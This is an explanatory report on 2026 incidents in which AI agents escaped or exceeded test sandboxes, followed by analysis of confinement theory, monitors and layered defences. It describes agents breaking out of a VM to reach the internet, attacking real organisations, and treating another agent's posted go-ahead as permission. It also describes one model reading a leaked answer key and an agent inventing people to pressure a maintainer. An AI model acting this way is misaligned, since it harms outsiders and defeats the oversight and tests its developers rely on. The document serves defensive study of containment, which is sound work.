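On 9 July, outbound network controls blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine beneath its container and tried to connect directly to the internet. The agent then went through the package service, whose traffic the controls allowed. This was a failure of complete mediation, because OpenAI checked the direct route but left an indirect one with much weaker checks. Cowork's list of approved destinations had a similar gap.

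Least privilege would have removed much of the opportunity for these failures. Test runs needed to read packages, but they could also write files that other runs could read, and agents could make the package service contact sites other than the few it needed to supply packages. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security firm LangGuard AI, went further and told The Stack that giving the sandboxed agents access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI's reason was that the agents had to install software during their work. An operator can often meet that need by installing a fixed set of packages beforehand, although this rules out some tasks that depend on an unexpected package. OpenAI eventually removed the service from the environment.

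The message board was also a failure of information flow. Text from one run entered another without being marked as coming from an unauthorised source, and agents sometimes took it as permission. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated it as authorisation and continued. Other agents that found the board refused to take part, and some argued with others about particular tactics.

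A workflow that tracked provenance could have labelled every message as untrusted and blocked any action that relied on it for authorisation. This would be awkward in a hacking test, which consists of acting on what untrusted programs return. A simpler remedy is to give each run its own read-only copy of the packages, so there is nowhere to leave a message.

### What OpenAI has repaired

OpenAI took emergency measures on 20 July, blocking ExploitGym and requiring every run in the affected research environment to use a microVM. At first, it also denied all outbound network access. By 25 July, it had stopped training and running the research model behind most of the activity, as well as models derived from it, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

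The longer-term plan in the August technical report lists its measures under "Changes made", but several were still under way:

| Repair | Purpose | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent network layers | The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each restrict connections, so a failure in one doesn't open a way out | Described as protecting high-risk runs in August, while OpenAI was still narrowing access across its research clusters |
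| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Code from a high-risk run doesn't share a kernel with its host | Required in the affected environment since 20 July; OpenAI was still building more isolated versions in August |
| Hardened shared services | No supporting service offers an easier route around the sandbox | Package service removed from the affected environment; work on other services continuing in August |
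| Faster shutdown | Staff can stop every run of a given test or agent at once, and severe alerts eventually stop runs automatically | Still in development in early September |

OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter that it was still working towards fully autonomous shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company also told them it had made the internet harder to reach during safety tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. OpenAI didn't give them the logs of the incident, so they had to take its account largely on trust.

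An incident soon tested the repairs. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that on 20 September an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

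Detection had clearly improved since July, when agents had been online for 11 days before the decisive alert. Stopping the run was still slow, even though OpenAI's August plan required staff to pause any activity that set off a most-severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The network repair also seems to have been incomplete. A second layer should have blocked the questions even if the first had a gap, so either this run didn't have both layers or both let the traffic through. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

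More cases came out as OpenAI searched its records. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting such problems. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another four, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, and took months to discover and disclose them. A 12-minute alert is therefore a good result for one run, but weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI notices problems elsewhere.

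### Connections that were already open

OpenAI's agents got online in July by defeating a barrier. In most of the other cases that came to light that summer, the internet connection was already open, by mistake or by design. Stronger virtual machines would not have prevented those cases, but checking the connection before each test began would have exposed the mistakes.

Several of the mistakes happened at one company, Irregular, which runs hacking tests for AI developers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). (The later Anthropic assessment mentioned at the start covers a fourth case.) The instructions had told Claude it was offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic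 and Irregular had left Irregular's environment connected to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data at an organisation whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model broke into its target but stopped once it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

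Anthropic didn't notice any of the incidents until it reread its records in July, though the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it could reach before publishing hadn't detected the intrusions either.

OpenAI (2026) reports the same problem at Irregular, where one of its models attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target. It attributes the incident to a misconfiguration rather than a sandbox escape. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta confirmed one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. One supplier's environment exposed outsiders to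 models from three developers, none of which had checked the connection well enough to catch the mistake.

An outside firm, Frontier Security, was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model downloaded the test's answer key from GitHub and read the solution instead of doing the task. It didn't attack anyone. Frontier had built the environment with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the network settings allowed connections to GitHub. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier called this a leak in the sandbox, while AISI replied that users are responsible for their own configuration. "Escape" seems the wrong word for what Kimi did, because the sandbox enforced its settings.

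It isn't always this clear whether an agent used an open connection or defeated a barrier. Even in OpenAI's July incident, the original message board relied on access the company had granted. The September case falls somewhere between the two, because the agent used a gap in a filter that was supposed to stop it.

### When internet access was intentional

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise in late July. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

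Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

The 8% overall rate also can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006. Every AISI run had an open connection and used the same difficult exercise, and AISI counted a wider range of actions, including failed attempts.

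In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledges that in several incidents human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

Difficulty also contributed here. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had told them which simulated networks to attack, but OpenAI notes that the instructions didn't explain which uses of the internet were allowed.

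The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. However, the setup lacked an operational limit on what agents could do online. An agent that only needs to download tools could work through a proxy that allows downloads from listed sites and blocks attempts to create accounts or send messages.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test live. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions, and will require staff to justify internet access for each test.

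Agents have also misused authorised access outside formal tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Nightingale Collective researchers traced activity on 12 more websites to OpenAI agents, which they believe were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. These agents had no sandbox to escape because OpenAI had authorised them to use the web.

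## Can sandboxes hold as models become more capable?

Computer scientists were asking how securely one program can confine another long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, much as a company might now run an agent on its contracts. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the bad results as evidence, but there will usually be no sign that it has secretly passed the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

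People still disagree about whether sandboxes can contain more capable models. Some expect a sufficiently capable model to find a flaw in any barrier that is practical to build. Others think the failures of 2026 came from incomplete designs, which engineers can correct.

### Three ways out of confinement

Lampson sorted leaks by the channel that carries them. A storage channel is a place, such as a file, where the confined program can write and an outsider can read. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill, which may carry more information than the customer intended. A covert channel is a side effect that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the machine. Later writers often use "covert channel" for hidden storage channels too.

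The failures described so far mostly involved storage channels, such as the OpenAI package service where agents left notes for each other, and legitimate channels, such as Cowork's approved connection to Anthropic. Engineers can close channels like these once they know about them.

Covert channels are harder to close because they can exist even in a kernel with no bugs. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, which deals with computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy, explains that these channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

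Total isolation would prevent leaks by barring the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected it as impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. A weaker rule lets the program call software that the customer trusts, but the customer must also confine any untrusted software the program calls. OpenAI's package service broke this rule because confined agents could call it and it had its own route to the internet.

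To block covert channels, the operating system can force the program's side effects into a pattern the customer has chosen, for example by slowing the program down. This can take a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also suggests limiting how much data a channel can carry. At one bit per second, copying a 256-bit encryption key takes just over four minutes, while copying a one-gigabyte file takes about 250 years. Such a limit would therefore protect a large model's weights well, but it would do little to protect a password.

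Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. That is still a good reason to distrust claims of perfect confinement.

### Influence through the people who read the answers

Philosophers and AI researchers later asked whether people could confine a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. They call such confinement boxing. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that it was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over several years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free.

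A sandbox could fail even if its software has no flaws. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a box that lets no information out would be pointless, because its builders want answers. Once they read the answers, the system can influence them. It might persuade or threaten them, or supply a design with a purpose they can't detect.

In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether a boxed AI could persuade people to release it. He played the AI in text conversations with two people who were confident they would keep it in, and both let it out. In three later rounds, with more money at stake, he won one and lost two. Five games with secret transcripts are weak evidence about a real system, but they show that some people overestimate their ability to resist persuasion.

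With current agents, human reviewers' inattention seems a bigger problem than their being persuaded. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands without anyone talking them into it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. An attentive person could resist the agent in that case, but this is little evidence that people could resist a much more capable system.

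One response is to restrict what the reader sees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building several slightly different question-answering systems and showing people an answer only if all the systems agree. But systems with similar training might share the same mistake or aim. Another option is to ask only for answers that ordinary software can check, such as mathematical proofs. The reader then doesn't have to trust the system's explanation, but most useful work can't be checked this way.

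Builders could also withhold information about people from a system, which would make it harder for the system to manipulate them. In the comments on the LessWrong post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, one person objects that a system without access to broad human knowledge would be much less useful. Another replies that a system restricted to science and engineering could still do some valuable work. Withholding information about people is mostly not an option for today's language models because they learn from human writing.

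### What a proof about a kernel can establish

Software flaws are easier to address than human ones, and in a small enough program, mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of them. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification describes. The specification defines what every system call should do, and the proof covers every possible sequence of calls, including those a hostile program might make, whereas testing can cover only a sample.

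Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces its access rules and, for suitable configurations, keeps information from flowing between components that should be separate. Researchers also proved that the compiled program matches the C code on some processors. Even a very capable agent cannot find a flaw that these proofs rule out, so it has to attack something they assume.

The proof assumes that the processor behaves as its description states and that devices can't write to memory they shouldn't touch. The Spectre flaws, published in 2018, let common processors leak data between programs that the software had kept apart correctly. The seL4 information-flow proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing, one of the main kinds of covert channel.

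An administrator also has to configure seL4 correctly, because the kernel enforces whatever access the configuration grants. If the administrator connects the agent's compartment to the internet by mistake, the kernel will allow the traffic. It would also have allowed traffic to OpenAI's package service, which the agents had permission to use.

Much of the software an agent needs is also outside the proof. seL4 is small because it leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to other programs. Coding agents mostly need Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. An operator can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which still confines an agent that takes over Linux to that virtual machine. But the agent might escape through any unverified service the virtual machine can reach, and it usually has to be able to reach the network service.

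### What a monitor can enforce

Even a bug-free reference monitor can't enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it when necessary. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* notes that such a monitor can reject an action based only on what the program has done so far.

The result is that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules whose violations become certain at some definite moment. If σ is a run and *p* is the rule, then:

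```
p(σ) is false   ⟹   σ has a finite beginning τ such that
                    p(τ followed by anything) is false
```

A monitor can enforce the rule "Never email anyone outside the company" because the first outside email would break it whatever happens next, so the monitor can block that email. It can't enforce "Every incident eventually gets resolved" because an unresolved incident might always be resolved tomorrow. The monitor can stop an agent from closing its session while an incident is open, but it can't make the agent resolve the incident.

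A monitor that watches a single run can't enforce noninterference either. Noninterference guarantees that secret data doesn't affect public results, and checking it requires comparing two runs. If an agent tells an outsider that a meeting is at three, the monitor can't tell whether the agent would have said four had a secret been different. Label tracking instead enforces a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as "nothing labelled secret goes to an outsider". This rule also blocks harmless messages, which is one reason these systems complete fewer tasks.

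*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds that a monitor can observe some events that it can't prevent. For instance, if a rule gives an agent an hour to delete a file, the monitor can track the time but can't stop it from passing. At best, a monitor can likewise observe what a person does after reading an agent's answer but not prevent it, so proofs about monitors don't settle Vinge's argument.

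Neither sort of proof can establish that the policy is the right one.

### What the 2026 evidence supports

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the July escape at OpenAI didn't need a frontier model. He believes that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable hacking software around it, could have done the same, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If he is right, the incident is weak evidence of how well a good sandbox would contain a capable model.

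The cryptographer Matthew Green gives evidence for both sides in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He notes that the agents exploited several flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about and that correct settings alone wouldn't have fixed. But he also notes that OpenAI rebuilt the package service without repairing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that these won't be enough for more capable agents without further research, better tools and changes in how companies work. They are cautiously optimistic that such investment would let control keep pace with capabilities, and they expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment, the effort to give models the right aims.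 They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast models would improve at hacking.

Many AI safety researchers see the same incidents mainly as alignment failures. They worry that agents will learn to hide their reasoning, which would weaken the monitoring that catches them now. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to an article by Kapoor and Narayanan, rejects their claim that control without alignment is enough. The two camps could agree on every repair to a sandbox and still disagree about whether control is enough, because only one expects the repairs to keep up with more capable models.

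Anthropic's experience partly supports the optimists. Its standard isolation components held, but the proxy it wrote for Cowork failed. Anthropic also describes three outside reports that Claude Code read and acted on a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer. Willison quotes a similar statement from Modal, a cloud provider, about OpenAI's agents taking over a customer's application. Modal said that the customer had left an endpoint open to anyone and that Modal's own isolation had held.

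But these components held mostly while agents were doing ordinary work, and a company can report only the failures it knows about. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a security researcher's view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much software to contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. A comment on the post adds that a stripped-down virtual machine was much harder to escape. This is more direct evidence about capable models than Anthropic's because it comes from a deliberate attempt to escape.

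The two findings are compatible. Standard components are more reliable than what most companies write themselves, but they can still fail against a determined and capable agent. If exposed software is the main problem, an operator should remove every feature the agent doesn't need and prefer components built for isolation.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds to the objection that sandboxes can't contain capable models. It traces the OpenAI breach to violations of known principles and concludes that designers have to apply those principles across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes. It acknowledges that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

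The paper also argues that explicit policies have advantages over trained behaviour. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and software can check the rules against a specification. Tightening a policy also never permits an action that the old policy excluded, whereas retraining a model may fix one behaviour and bring back another.

All of this depends on enforcement working, which the pessimists doubt. The reply shows that the known failures have remedies, but the software that applies those remedies may have unknown flaws. The pessimists probably have the better case for large systems, at least until someone shows that an ordinary virtual machine can withstand a model trained to attack it. The optimists' case is stronger for a small component that has few functions, rarely changes and is perhaps formally verified.

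Defenders can also use capable models to find and repair flaws before an agent exploits them. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the damage it might do, and expects that releasing similar models more widely will become appropriate as defenders harden critical systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is plausible but uncertain that better agents will favour attackers. Repairs accumulate in software that rarely changes, but a large service that gets new code every week keeps getting new flaws.

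### How much extra layers help

If any single barrier might fail, the natural answer is to use several. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a single layer.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let β be the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that defeats both, such as a flaw in a kernel they share. If each layer fails with probability *p*, then approximately:

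```
P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²
```

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 0.90% |
| 100% | 1% |

If even 10% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, two layers are about eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower the chance of a joint failure only from 0.11% to 0.10%, so removing the shared cause would help far more.

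An agent that took over the guest kernel in Cowork's virtual machine could defeat four of the six main isolation mechanisms at once, so counting them as six layers would greatly overstate the protection. Anthropic keeps those four minimal and relies on the two outside the guest.

Greater capability can make layers fail together even when they share no flaw. If nine runs in ten involve an agent that can't break either layer, and in the tenth each layer independently fails 10% of the time, then each layer fails in 1% of runs overall. But both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of runs, ten times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent across all runs, because an agent that can break one layer is more likely to break the other. Failure rates measured on weaker models are therefore a poor guide to how well the layers will together contain a stronger one.

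Attackers can also bypass more than one model-based layer at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers prepared separate attacks on a model and on the model guarding it, then combined them to get past both. Layers can interfere with each other too. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code by the researcher Johann Rehberger in which auto mode let a harmful program start. In a few runs, Claude detected the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

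Separate sandboxes may not be independent if agents can exchange text. Green, quoted by Willison, compares OpenAI's package service with the email and shared documents that personal agents use. If instructions from one agent change what the next one does, and that agent passes them on, the instructions could spread like a computer worm without breaking any sandbox.

Layers can also give defenders time to respond, a benefit the multiplication leaves out. An agent usually has to get through them one after another, so breaking the outermost one can set off an alarm while the rest still hold. This helps only if someone responds before the agent gets through the next layer.

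### What narrower access costs

Lampson defined confinement so that any program could be prevented from leaking, but didn't promise that every program would still work. In the Flowsh tests, for example, the strict sandbox stopped every attack, but the agent could finish almost none of the command-line tasks.

How much an agent loses without internet access depends on the job. An agent that reviews a fixed set of contracts loses little. One that has to build unfamiliar software may need packages that nobody thought to install beforehand. Because the agent has less access, the operator can let it work with fewer approvals.

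The trade-off between containment and usefulness gets harder as models become more capable, because confining them means giving up more useful work. Anthropic writes that the growing downside of not deploying agents is a strong reason to use them, provided that companies can make the products safe. An operator under that pressure may open a connection that the sandbox would otherwise block, and the agent could then get out without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

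Splitting a job between two agents can recover some of the lost usefulness. One agent, with internet access but no private files, could gather public material for a second agent that has the private files but no network access. Hidden instructions in the material might still mislead the second agent, but it would have no network connection to send the files over. Its report would go to a person, who would have to read it carefully before acting on it or passing it on.
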